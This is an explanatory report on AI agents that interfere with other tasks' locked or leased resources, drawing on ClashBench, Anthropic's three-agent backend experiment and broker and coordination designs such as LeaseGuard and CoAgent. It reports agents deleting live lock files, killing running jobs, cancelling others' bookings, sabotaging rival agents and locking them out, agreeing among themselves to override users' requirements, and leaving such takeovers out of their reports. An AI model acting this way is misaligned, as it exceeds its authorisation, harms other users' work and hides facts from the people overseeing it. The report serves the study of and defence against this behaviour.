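The lock and lease category covers database write locks, deployment locks, flock jobs, Redis locks and similar devices, as well as eight everyday arrangements, such as someone else's laundry-room booking. Locks did not reliably make agents stop, and incumbents that held a lock or lease fared no better than those whose files anyone could silently replace. The two categories involve different tasks, so this comparison doesn't show that adding a lock to a particular file would be useless.

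In the lock and lease cases, deliberate interference ranged from 21.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code to 76.3% for Qwen3.7-Flash in OpenCode. Successful preemption ranged from 30.6% for MiniMax-M3 in OpenCode to 73.3% for Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code. The percentages imply that the category has 38 cases, so one case moves a system's rate by more than two points, and small differences between systems mean little.

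Successful preemption was, oddly, slightly more common than deliberate interference in this category. The gap was large for Claude Sonnet 5, at 35.1% against 21.6%. In at least about an eighth of its runs, the incumbent failed even though the judge found no deliberate act against it. Some of these failures may be accidental, and others may result from acts the judge missed. The cause makes little difference to the incumbent's owner, and an operator who looked only for agents that break locks on purpose would overlook these failures.

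Successful preemption also takes skill, because the agent has to finish its own task. In Claude Code, GLM-4.7 and the newer GLM-5.3 deliberately interfered at similar rates over all categories (52.5% and 56.6%), but GLM-4.7 completed the takeover in 33.0% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 47.3%. Deliberate interference is therefore a better measure than successful preemption of whether a model defers to others.

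At least one system successfully preempted the incumbent in 203 of the 268 cases, so the results do not depend on a few peculiar cases. Every system did so in at least a quarter of its runs. Agents successfully preempted the incumbent less often in the 20 everyday cases, at a rate of 26.9%. Perhaps a calendar entry or a family trip makes it more obvious that a person will be affected, though these tasks also differ from the others in many ways.

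### A live lock that looked like clutter

Git creates a file called index.lock while it changes its record of a repository's files, and any other Git command that needs to change that record stops with an error. Git deletes the file when it finishes. If it crashes first, the file stays behind, and programmers routinely delete it by hand.

In one ClashBench run, an agent tried to check out some code and got an error because another process held index.lock. The agent wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", deleted the file, and took over the operation. This would have been the right thing to do with an abandoned lock, but the other process was still using this one. (Git conflicts count as name collisions in *ClashBench*, so the lock figures probably exclude this case and understate how often agents broke something that a programmer would call a lock.)

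Other agents made the same kind of mistake. GLM-5.3 called an audio file a "stale" placeholder and replaced it, although a recorder was still writing to it and the file had grown by the time the agent read it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B called the memory of two running training jobs "stale GPU allocations" and killed both jobs. Another agent paused the incumbent's processes, described this as less destructive, and resumed them later. The researchers offer these as examples and do not estimate how often agents reason this way.

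With a lease, a timer that everyone agreed to beforehand determines when a holder counts as gone. These agents instead judged for themselves whether the holder had gone, at a moment when deciding that it had would let them finish their task. Checking would often have been easy, because an agent on the same machine can usually look up whether the process that holds a lock is still running.

### What agents did after noticing the conflict

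In most of the runs where agents interfered, they had explicitly recognised the conflict. Out of every 100 runs, agents recognised it in about 65 and went on to interfere in 44 of those. They interfered in 13 of the other 35. The higher rate among agents that recognised the conflict does not necessarily mean that noticing it made them more aggressive, since an agent that never identifies the incumbent has less opportunity to act against it. But better detection alone would not solve the problem, because agents that knew about the incumbent interfered about two-thirds of the time.

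In 65.6% of the runs where the agent told the user about the conflict, it interfered before the user had made any decision, so the report came too late to protect the incumbent. The agent stopped and left the matter to the user in only 19.4% of these runs. The agents could run commands without a person's approval, so nothing forced them to wait, but they could have ended the run with an explanation, which would not have counted as interference.

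The researchers then tested how much one added sentence of instruction would help. It told the agent that the container was shared and asked it to "avoid affecting existing processes or workloads". In separate runs, they told the agent that the container was isolated and that it could stop local processes if necessary. The table gives the average results for locks and leases across the 30 systems.

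| Added instruction | Deliberate interference | Successful preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid affecting existing work | 43% | 49% |
| None | 53% | 55% |
| You may stop local processes | 63% | 61% |

Across all types of conflict, asking agents to protect existing work lowered deliberate interference by 6.9 percentage points and successful preemption by 5.9. Giving them permission to stop processes raised these by 7.7 and 6.1 points. Both instructions changed how agents responded to conflicts but had little effect on how often agents noticed them.

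The figures for agents with permission to stop local processes need a different reading, because the benchmark's judge counts stopping a process as interference even though the user's authorisation may make it legitimate. The permission made strikingly little difference, since agents without it already behaved much of the time as if they had it.

Some systems responded well to the request. Claude Sonnet 5's deliberate interference in lock and lease cases fell from 22% to zero. In 16% of its runs, about six of the 38 cases, Sonnet 5 still completed its own task while the incumbent failed. An agent can apparently avoid deliberate interference and still break something that another task depends on. GPT-5.6-Terra's interference fell from 26% to 11%, but the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode rose from 37% to 43%, a difference of two or three cases that may be due to chance.

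### Takeovers that the user never hears about

The researchers also audited the final answers from runs with both deliberate interference and successful preemption. In 31.9% of these runs, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done to the incumbent. In one run, a user asked Qwen3.8-Max to book a room for eight people and invite some clients. The only suitable room was reserved for a team's recurring meeting, so the agent cancelled that meeting, booked the room, and told the user that the client meeting was booked and the invitations had gone out.

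The audit measures omission, which the researchers call deceptive concealment, though an agent might leave the conflict out because it writes short summaries or thinks the step was routine. However, the audit was lenient, counting even a vague remark about freeing an occupied resource as disclosure. The rate barely changed with the instructions, from 32.8% when agents had been asked to protect existing work to 31.2% when they had permission to stop processes, so agents that had ignored a request to leave other tasks alone were no more likely to admit it.

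*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for similar failures in programming agents, uses the term "harmful success" for a completed task that also causes unintended harm. It notes that the apparent success may reassure the user, so the harm goes unnoticed. When an agent breaks a lock, the person harmed may instead be the owner of the process that held it, who never sees the agent's final answer. Operators therefore need a record of broken locks that does not come from the agent.

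### How far the rates carry

These rates come from a stress test in which the researchers built a conflict into every case and excluded runs where it did not arise as planned. The frequency of such incidents in ordinary use depends on how often an agent meets a conflict, how often it can override the other holder's claim, and how often it then does so. ClashBench measures only the last. If one task in 1,000 met such a conflict, and agents could override the claim in half of those cases, the 44.5% rate would mean about two incidents in every 10,000 tasks. The first two figures are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones.

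The test could also be unfair to the agents. Containers usually belong to a single task, so an agent that finds a lock in one has some reason to think it is left over from earlier work. This is a good objection to the results without instructions, but a weaker one to the runs where the agent was told that the container was shared and other work was running there, because successful preemption was still 38.2% in those runs.

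Most systems ran each case only once. This weakens detailed comparisons more than the overall rates, which rest on thousands of runs. For example, the same model made different decisions about interference in Claude Code and OpenCode in 17.9% of matched cases. In one case, the agent refused to stop the incumbent without authorisation under Claude Code but killed it under OpenCode. The researchers attribute such differences to the combination of model and harness, but some would probably appear if the same combination ran twice.

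The model that judged interference could also be wrong. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 49. They also agreed with all 50 verdicts they checked about final answers. The measure of successful preemption does not rely on this judge, so the central finding would hold even if the judge were less accurate.

The most important limitation is that every agent had enough privilege to break the lock. The results therefore apply to locks that depend on an agent's cooperation, and don't show how agents behave when they can't remove a lock. The researchers recommend minimal privileges, isolation and tools that account for who owns a resource.

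### Three agents with incompatible orders

ClashBench's incumbents are ordinary programs that cannot resist an agent. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which the other parties were also agents and could resist. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, to rewrite one Python backend on a fourth machine, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. All three had administrator access, and none knew about the others at the start. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

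No lock protected the backend, and a lock would only have made the agents take turns replacing each other's versions. Someone had to decide which language the backend should use, and none of the agents had the authority to do so.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. The researchers sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | What it means |
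|---|---|
| Force | One agent shuts the others out by revoking their access |
| Passivity | All agents but one refuse to continue |
| Truce | All agents agree on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on when the episode ends |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or never settled. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each* quotes a Business Insider estimate that these two settled about 60% of their episodes by force. The older models left dozens of episodes unsettled after four hours, whereas Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly finished within two hours.

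A truce could be a good result. In many successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed the harmful code they had deployed, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. ClashBench's researchers want agents to behave much like this, but these agents did so only after the damage was done.

Other truces left the users out. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the best performance. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest, expecting that Rust would probably win, and the other two agents conceded and abandoned what their users had asked for. A commentator's main complaint in the blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) is that two of the three users' requirements disappear in an agreement that only the agents made. The contest was orderly and arguably fair between the agents, but the choice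 of language was the users' to make.

### Why a 98% truce rate and a 44.5% preemption rate can both be right

Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.6 in the same setting, and that improvement is probably real, but it does not show that newer models have largely learned to respect one another's work. The 98% describes how episodes ended, while ClashBench counts what agents did during them. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking others out and then undid the lockout, and the researchers recorded a truce. ClashBench's judge would still have counted the initial lockout as deliberate interference. Since every model in Anthropic's experiment turned to sabotage, the rate of deliberate interference by ClashBench's measure might well have been high for all of them, including Mythos 5.

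A truce also requires another party to negotiate with. An agent whose changes keep disappearing soon has evidence that another party exists, and over four hours it has many reasons to negotiate. A process that holds a lock file doesn't interfere in this way, so an agent that deletes the file usually completes its own task and has no reason to reconsider. The three agents were also copies of one model. The same researchers found that such copies tend to make the same decisions, which may make agreement easier than it would be among agents from different companies.

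Claude Sonnet 5 is the only model in both experiments. Over all types of conflict, it had the lowest rates in ClashBench, deliberately interfering in 31.6% of runs and successfully preempting the incumbent in 25.2%. This fits the idea that newer Claude models are more careful, but even the most careful system tested took over the incumbent's resource in about a quarter of runs. Running Mythos 5 on ClashBench would test the idea more directly.

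Models newer than those in either experiment may do better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the boundaries it has been given. The claim accompanies results from the company's own audit, which uses thousands of simulated scenarios. An agent that respects stated boundaries might still delete index.lock, because a lock file left by an unknown process is a much weaker signal than an instruction from the user.

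## An experiment with leases enforced by a broker

In ClashBench, every agent could remove the lock blocking it. Zhu and colleagues' *LeaseGuard*, from September 2026, prevents this by making the agent ask a broker to carry out each action. The broker checks whether the action would displace a task that already holds the resource. It is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one.

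### One request, step by step

Suppose a training job called train-41 saves its progress in /data/run-41 and holds a lease on that directory. To free disk space, a second task called cleanup sends a request to delete everything in /data/latest.

The broker first works out which files the request would affect. Here /data/latest is a link to /data/run-41, so a broker that looked up only the name in the request would find no lease. By following the link, the broker finds the lease held by train-41. It then checks whether train-41 is healthy, for instance whether its process is still running. Finally, it classifies the request by its effect, because deleting the files would ruin train-41's work but listing them would not.

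The broker can then respond in five ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Admit | cleanup may list the files |
| Limit | cleanup may write to the same disk, but only 20 gigabytes |
| Redirect | cleanup gets space on another disk |
| Wait | cleanup waits until train-41 finishes |
| Refuse | The broker blocks the deletion |

The rule behind these responses can be written in symbols. Let q be the task that makes the request, o the operation, r the resource and h the task that holds the lease on it. The broker may admit the request only if

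q = h ∨ ¬leased(r) ∨ ¬healthy(h) ∨ ¬harms(o, h) ∨ override(r, o)

where leased(r) means that a lease on r exists and has not expired. In words, the requester must be the holder, or there must be no current lease, or the holder must be unhealthy, or the operation must do the holder no harm, or an operator must have approved this operation on this resource. None of these is true of cleanup's deletion.

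The protection can fail at any of the five terms. A task can give a false name, a healthy holder can miss a renewal, and a health check can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that a false "unhealthy" reading leaves a live holder unprotected, while an out-of-date "healthy" reading delays a legitimate takeover. If the broker misses a link, it checks the wrong resource.

Mistakes about a tool's effects can be just as harmful. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested a different authorisation system on 9,584 cases and found no unsafe actions when its descriptions of the tools were correct. When they labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97% of the cases ended in an unsafe action.

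### An override that works once

A takeover is sometimes the right decision, for example when the operator needs the disk space more than the training run. LeaseGuard allows this with a token that permits one operation on one resource, works once and soon expires. Zhu and colleagues say that only authenticated operators should be able to issue these tokens, never the model, and that the broker should keep a receipt. The token gives much narrower permission than ClashBench did, which let agents stop any local process their task required.

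The prototype keeps its record of used tokens only in memory. If the broker restarts before a used token expires, it loses that record and might accept the token again. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, or what happens when two requests present the same token at once.

Even if the list of used tokens were saved to disk, an agent could still ask for a new token, just as it can make up a new idempotency key. Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of a high-risk action was unclear. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of trials, and in 58% when the confirmation was lost. A system that tracked only individual tokens issued a new one every time.

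Their own system, CapLease, keeps a durable record of the approval and of how many actions it covers. Any later request for the same action leads back to that record. This blocked all 4,036 repeats. The researchers also killed and restarted the software in 12,000 tests, which produced no extra actions provided the outside service recognised repeated requests. A second version, which kept the same records on a server and did not send the details with the request, did equally well. LeaseGuard could therefore probably get the same protection by keeping its overrides in a database, without a new kind of token.

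*Agenra* (2026), another system that checks agents' calls, marks an approval as used before the tool runs. If it recorded the use afterwards, a crash between the two steps could leave the approval looking unused even though the action had happened.

### Sixty conflicts and five arms

Zhu and colleagues wrote 60 new conflict scenarios, 12 in each of five families that follow ClashBench's types, and gave each scenario a matched control. Two small models run locally, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and IBM's Granite 3.3 with 2 billion, chose from a fixed menu of actions. The harm was real but confined to disposable containers with no network connection.

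The experiment had five arms: no protection, a prompt that asked the model to preserve existing work, a deny-list of dangerous operations, a plain mutex, and LeaseGuard. Two models each ran 60 conflict scenarios and 60 controls in every arm, for a total of 1,200 runs. The main comparison is between the prompt and LeaseGuard in the conflict scenarios, with 120 runs per arm.

| | Protective prompt | LeaseGuard |
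|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised preemption | 73.3% (88 runs) | 0% |
| Safe completion | 21.7% (26 runs) | 91.7% (110 runs) |

A safe completion is a run in which the requested task succeeds and the incumbent survives. The 95% confidence interval for the 70-point improvement is 60.8 to 79.2 points. The share of runs in which the requested task succeeded, safely or not, fell by 3.3 points, or four runs, which could be chance. The models usually completed the task in both arms, but in the prompt-only arm the incumbent usually did not survive those runs.

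The 91.7% reflects the scenarios as much as the broker. The 110 runs that succeeded without harming the incumbent must have had a safe way to finish, such as a free port or a spare directory. A broker can point an agent to an alternative only if one exists. When the disk is full and there is nowhere else to write, the broker can only refuse the request or make the agent wait.

The deny-list also prevented harm, but it did so by blocking most of the work. Safe completion is therefore the more useful measure.

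### Why the mutex changed nothing

The arm with the mutex had exactly the same results as the arm with no protection. The mutex made the broker admit requests one at a time but did not record who owned the resource. In the example, train-41 is training and has no request in progress, so the mutex is free and cleanup can take it and delete the files.

| Mechanism | What it checks | cleanup deletes train-41's files | cleanup deletes its own files |
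|---|---|---|---|
| Mutex | Whether another request is in progress | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deny-list | The kind of operation | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ownership lease | Who holds the resource, and whether that task is healthy | Blocked | Allowed |

Zhu and colleagues stored 561 model responses for the 1,200 runs and reused many of them. The results of the unprotected arm and the mutex arm had to match exactly, because both arms used the same choices and the mutex never blocked any of them. The comparison illustrates the difference between order and entitlement, but it doesn't measure how agents behave around a mutex.

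A different mutex would also have done better. If train-41 had held an enforced lock on its directory for the whole run, cleanup could not have deleted anything. But such a lock does record an owner, and adding an expiry time and a health check would make it close to LeaseGuard's lease. How long the holder keeps the lock and whether the broker enforces it matter more than whether the developer calls it a mutex or a lease.

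### Borrowing the incumbent's name

The first version of the broker failed a stress test in which a request carried a forged task identity. If cleanup can identify itself as train-41, then q = h, and the broker treats the deletion as the owner deleting its own files. The training run is then lost even if every other check works.

The second version, which produced the results above, rejected the forgery. Zhu and colleagues reran the tests unchanged and kept the records of the failure. The main benchmark would probably never have revealed the problem, since a model that picks actions from a menu has little opportunity to invent a name.

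Other brokers tie names to cryptographic keys. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes one in about 160 lines of Python. Its tokens are signed, so changing the name on a token invalidates it, and an agent that passes on its access can only narrow it. The broker blocked all four attacks that succeeded against an ordinary agent system, including the use of a stolen token. Four attacks are a small test, and a signature can't distinguish two tasks that share a key. If an operator starts ten agents with one credential, the broker identifies all ten by the same name.

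*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that goes further by keeping each machine's key in a separate hardware device, so an attacker who takes over the machine's software still can't copy the key. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system.

### When a healthy task misses a renewal

The second version of LeaseGuard still exposed a healthy incumbent whose lease had run out. The rule explains why. An expired lease is enough to admit the request, whatever the health check finds. The remedy that Zhu and colleagues call health-aware expiry amounts to replacing an "or" with an "and": to take over a resource that someone has leased, the broker would need

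¬leased(r) ∧ ¬healthy(h)

If train-41 missed a renewal, it would keep its directory as long as it passed the health check. But under this rule a task that looks healthy can keep a resource forever, and the broker depends heavily on a check that may be hard to get right.

Making renewals more reliable seems simpler. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for agents to report their condition. A server marks an agent unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a signal, which allows for one lost message and some delay. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, the server waits 25 seconds.

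It is hard to decide which part of the agent should send the heartbeat. Background heartbeats, like background renewals, continue even if the agent is stuck. If the main loop sends them instead, a healthy agent that waits 90 seconds for the model looks dead after 25 seconds. Gosmar and colleagues recommend using the main loop, together with a counter that goes up after each model call, tool call or message. If the counter stops for longer than the agent said it might, the server marks the agent as stalled. Tasks waiting for a person's approval are exempt, so a broker that relied on this check would let a task keep its lease for as long as the person took to answer.

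Renewal is also weak evidence that the holder still needs the resource. In a test in *Nexus* (2026), two deployed agents received no commands for two hours while heartbeats and renewals continued in the background. Both then completed a new task. Background renewal is useful for an assistant that should always be available, but it would also let an idle agent keep a graphics card all afternoon.

Marcus' *src.core.assignment_lease module* documents part of a system that runs many agents in parallel and extends an agent's lease whenever the agent uses a tool. Before taking a task back, the system checks for recent activity in the agent's files. Holding the central lock during these checks would delay other agents' renewals and could make working agents appear to have expired, which is the problem the checks are meant to prevent. The system therefore copies the list of overdue leases and releases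 the lock before checking the files.

The third remedy is a grace period. In *T1* (2026), a report on training agents in steps of about an hour, a new process gets 600 seconds before regular health checks begin, because it may have to compile code first. After that, checks run every 30 seconds and the process has 120 seconds to respond. If a broker used the same numbers, a task that crashed just after starting could block a resource for over ten minutes, and one that crashed later could block it for about two and a half. These delays would be acceptable for a training directory but long for a web server's port.

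It helps to record ownership separately from activity. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) uses a lock file to record who owns a project and a heartbeat lease to record whether the owner is working, waiting or idle, with "unknown" also allowed. A system that merges the two records can show a dead worker as running. A broker would still need a rule for "unknown". If it protected the current owner, it would fail closed, but a machine that lost its network connection could block everyone else until an operator used an override.

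Another approach is to make a mistaken expiry less harmful. When a lease runs out in Metere's system, a supervisor pauses the holder's process and resumes it when the lease returns. A missed renewal therefore delays the work but doesn't lose any of it. But a paused process still occupies its memory, so pausing train-41 would not free the graphics card for anyone else. Marcus takes the task away but passes on the progress that the old agent had already committed, according to Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System*. *HearthNet* (2026), which runs agents in a smart home, treats an agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats. An agent that returns with an expired lease has to catch up with the current state and request a new lease.

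Zhu and colleagues did not test long-running renewal, and their scenarios had only one incumbent lease per resource. The "limit" response is harder with several incumbents. Suppose train-41 uses 40 gigabytes of a 100-gigabyte disk and the broker limits a newcomer to 50. If the broker repeats that calculation for a second newcomer before the first has written anything, the three tasks together can try to use 140 gigabytes.

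*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests testing such systems by giving the scheduler a false or outdated picture of its workers and comparing the outcome with a normal run. Sun and colleagues used this method in 2022 to find bugs in mature software for managing Kubernetes clusters. For LeaseGuard, a tester could report a healthy task as dead, or delay its renewals, and see which files survive.

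### Actions outside the broker and stronger models

LeaseGuard's 0% covers only actions that go through the broker. All actions in this experiment did, but an agent with a shell might go around it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about the whole field: where a system places its check determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block.

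The most direct solution is to remove the agent's own access. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), the agent gets a handle to a resource instead of the real credentials. The handle works only through the broker, and each protected action uses up a permit.

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) adds a way to detect writes that bypass the broker. Programming agents declare which files they intend to change, and the broker admits changes that don't conflict with anyone else's. The system combines leases with operating-system locks and fencing tokens. Before each write, it also compares the repository's state with the expected state, so an outside change makes the next request fail. This check detects a bypass only after it has happened, and it misses changes to untracked files that git ignores. It would not bring back a process that an agent had killed.

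Nikolaev tested four arrangements on six pairs of programming tasks, using DeepSeek V4 models. With Claim Plane, agents passed all six pairs when they had to claim every file they might need at the start, but this forced the tasks in each pair to run one after the other. They passed three when they could claim some files later. Without Claim Plane, agents passed two pairs when working in parallel and four when working in turn. The two arrangements that ran everything in turn both avoided overlapping work, yet their results differed by two pairs, so differences of this size may well be noise. Nikolaev presents the test only as a sign that the mechanism works.

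No one appears to have published a replication of LeaseGuard or tested it with a larger model. Model size matters less for the 0% result than for the actions the fixed menu left out, because the broker applies the same rule to a request whoever sends it. A stronger agent with a shell could look for a route the broker doesn't guard, find a second name for a resource, or try another task's identity. It might also be better at finding a safe alternative after a refusal, so the completion rate could rise or fall.

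There is stronger evidence that the protective prompt is weak. In ClashBench, a similar instruction still left successful preemption at 38.2% across 17 models, most of them much larger. That is about half the 73.3% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Metere provides the closest evidence on enforcement with agents that write their own commands. Sixteen agents tried to start 24 jobs on a computing cluster because of instructions planted by the tester, and also made 108 legitimate attempts. A gate parsed each command and refused any it couldn't interpret. It blocked all 24 jobs and allowed all 108 legitimate attempts. The gate checked jobs against a site's policy, but did not check whether a job would displace someone else's.

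## Experiments with agents that compete for shared state

LeaseGuard checks one request at a time, which suits harm caused by a single action, such as deleting another task's files. Agents can also do damage through a combination of actions that each look too reasonable for any broker to refuse. Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live Kubernetes cluster while testing CoAgent, their system for coordinating agents.

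### A repair and a canary release

A faulty update had left three services running a bad image (the packaged program that a service runs). Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the correct image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of one of these services, geo, by creating a second copy with the same image. Engineers test a canary by sending it a small share of live traffic.

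| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three with the bad image |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 | A restores the correct image on its three services |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. The canary had no running copies yet, so no alarm would go off until the release sent real traffic to it.

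Lyu and colleagues think no stronger model would have acted differently, because every step was correct when it happened. That seems slightly too strong, because A's closing check listed the new canary, which A decided was outside the incident, and a more thorough agent might have looked at its image. But if B had created the canary just after that check, A could not have found it.

Giving the agents separate objects to write to did not help. Agent A only changed existing services and agent B only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same object, but each still went wrong because of something it had read.

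### Which agent came first

The run was not serializable, because executing the two agents one after the other, in either order, would have changed the reads or the final state. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found four services to repair instead of three. Either way, the canary would have ended up with the correct image.

An engineer can test whether a run is serializable by working out which agent must come before which. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A. But A listed the services before B added the canary, so A must also come before B, and no order satisfies both requirements. When one agent reads what another wrote, or both write to the same object, the agent that wrote first must come first. If these requirements never form a cycle, the run is serializable.

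### Why long transactions strain database methods

Two-phase locking and optimistic concurrency control would both have prevented the bad canary, but their overhead grows with the length of the transaction.

Suppose other agents change something that an agent has read about once every ten minutes, at random times. Under optimistic control, a transaction that lasts t seconds fails its final check with probability

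1 − e^(−t/600)

The probability that an attempt fails is less than one in 100,000 for a transaction of five milliseconds and 39% for one of five minutes. Agents also read widely, for example by searching a whole repository or listing every service in a cluster. If the agent reads ten times as much, so that changes come once a minute, the probability for a five-minute transaction is over 99%, and the agent would need about 150 attempts on average to succeed.

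Under two-phase locking, agents cause deadlocks when they read a lot of shared state. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary example this way, both agents locked what they read at the start. B then needed to add a service to the list that A had locked, and A needed to change geo, which B had locked. About 16 seconds in, neither could continue. The system cancelled B, which had to wait for A to finish and then redo all its work. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 for running the agents one after the other. Optimistic control took 63.7 seconds, because B finished its work, failed the conflict check and had to discard about 32 seconds of work.

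Optimistic control also requires changes to wait in a private buffer until the final check, and many actions can't. An agent debugging a cluster has to apply a change and see what happens before it can choose its next step. Two-phase locking has a related problem when an agent is cancelled, because the agent's changes have already taken effect and something has to reverse them.

Chroma, a database company, ran into these difficulties with a swarm of agents that maintain a wiki. Escriva explains in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that Chroma kept the locks but gave up rollback. If an older agent needs a page that a younger one has locked, the younger agent loses its locks and starts again, but the pages it has finished stay in the wiki. This preserves reasoning that has already been paid for, but it can leave a set of related edits half done. It would be a poor way to contain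 an agent, because stopping one that had gone wrong would leave its edits in place.

### How CoAgent works

CoAgent assigns the agents an order at launch, then runs them all at the same time. It aims for the result they would have produced by running one at a time in that order. Each tool declares which objects it reads and writes, so the software between the agents and their tools can track what each agent depends on.

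When an agent reads an object, CoAgent returns a value that includes what agents earlier in the order have written so far and leaves out what later agents have written. The agent then carries on without waiting to see whether an earlier agent will change the object again.

If an earlier agent changes a value that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notification with the new value. The later agent decides whether the change matters to its plan and, if so, repairs only the steps that relied on the old value. In the canary example, A came first. When A repaired geo's image 15.7 seconds into the run, CoAgent notified B, which reread the image and corrected the canary with one command. B finished the repair 6.4 seconds after A's change, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds, about as long as the uncoordinated run that went wrong. A did not need to know about the canary,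 because the canary did not exist yet in the chosen order.

Writes take effect immediately, so they can happen in the wrong order. When they do, CoAgent undoes the later agent's write, applies the earlier agent's, and then reapplies the later one. (If the later write was a blind write, CoAgent can leave it in place.) Every tool therefore has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, a second that makes the change, and a third that reverses it. For instance, a tool that drops a database first saves a copy of the database's structure and contents.

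Without a fixed order, agents that notify each other of changes might never stop revising their work. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. Both write 4. If each then gets a notification of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on forever. With a fixed order, only the second agent gets notifications. The first sets x to 4 and is finished, and the second corrects y from 4 to 2.

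### Ten contended workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, where agents repair faults in a live cluster. They paired each task with a second agent whose work would conflict with the first agent's. They ran each method ten times on each of the ten pairs, always with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A trial passed if its final state matched the result of running the two agents one after the other, in either order.

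| Method | Correct results | Speed | Tokens | Conflicts per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | Reference | 1 | 1 | None |
| No coordination | 13% of trials | About 1.5 | About 1 | Not handled |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than without coordination | 1.04 | Above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | Far more than without coordination | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts |
| CoAgent | About 5 points below the reference | 1.4 | 1.15 | Repaired by the agents |

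CoAgent kept most of the speed of uncoordinated work, while the two older methods lost nearly all of it. However, the experiment put those methods at a disadvantage because every pair had a built-in conflict, and in ordinary work many pairs would have none. An agent that lost a conflict also restarted with no memory of its first attempt. If the system had kept that memory and shown the agent what had changed, the agent might have repaired its work much as CoAgent's agents did.

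Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found lower overhead for optimistic control. One form of it added about 8% to token use on one workload and had no clear effect on the others, while locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another. In Khan's design, an operation is one read, one stretch of inference and one write, so a failed check wastes much less work than in CoAgent's tests, where a failure could discard an entire task. Developers can therefore reduce the overhead of enforced control by making transactions smaller, but a small transaction does not protect everything the agent read earlier in the task.

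### How far to trust the agent's judgement

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's runs are equivalent to the chosen order, but the proof makes three assumptions. Each agent must be able to do its task correctly when it runs alone. It must act only through registered tools, within what those tools declare, and read each notification before its next action. It must also correctly judge which of its steps a change affects.

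The last assumption failed in five of the 100 trials, in which the agent received the notification and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. These trials had only two agents and short tasks, and the failure rate could be higher with more agents or longer tasks. If an agent had a 5% chance of misjudging each notification, independently of the others, a job with 20 important notifications would go wrong 64% of the time.

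The content of the message probably matters a great deal. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) gave three models 40 questions about a set of files and changed a relevant fact just after the model had read it. With no warning, the models answered between 38% and 60% of the questions correctly. A bare alert that the file had changed raised this to between 58% and 78%. When the software corrected or removed the old text in the model's context, all three models answered every question correctly. The bare alert left the model to open the file again. CoAgent's notification includes the new value, which may explain part of CoAgent's better result.

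CoAgent also depends on correct declarations, because it can't notify an agent of a change to something unless the agent's read of it was declared. In tests of an earlier system by Khan, 74% of the reads on one programming workload bypassed the point where that system recorded them. CoAgent addresses this by removing the agent's shell. An agent that needs a new tool has to ask a second, privileged agent, which can inspect the target system but not change it. This tool-builder writes the tool and declares what it reads and writes, so a mistake by the tool-builder could cause any agent to miss notifications.

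### Advisory control is not containment

Lyu and colleagues call their approach advisory because the system reports a conflict and the agent chooses the remedy. They argue mainly that this avoids wasted work. If one agent adds an unimportant line to a log that another agent has read, optimistic control cancels the second agent's work. An agent that understands its task can ignore the change and keep working.

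An enforced check can also avoid this waste if it tests the facts that make the action safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to publish a data snapshot because it passed validation. An audit note and a failed validation would both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation would make publishing it unsafe. In the paper's tests on a real database, a version check blocked 80% of the actions that followed a harmless change. A check on the facts, such as whether validation had passed, blocked none of them, and it let through no action that was unsafe under the conditions it listed.

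Such a check can block only the hazards written into its conditions. Zheng and colleagues added five that were not, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and the check let all five through. An agent might notice a danger that nobody listed, which is a good reason to use notifications as well as an enforced check.

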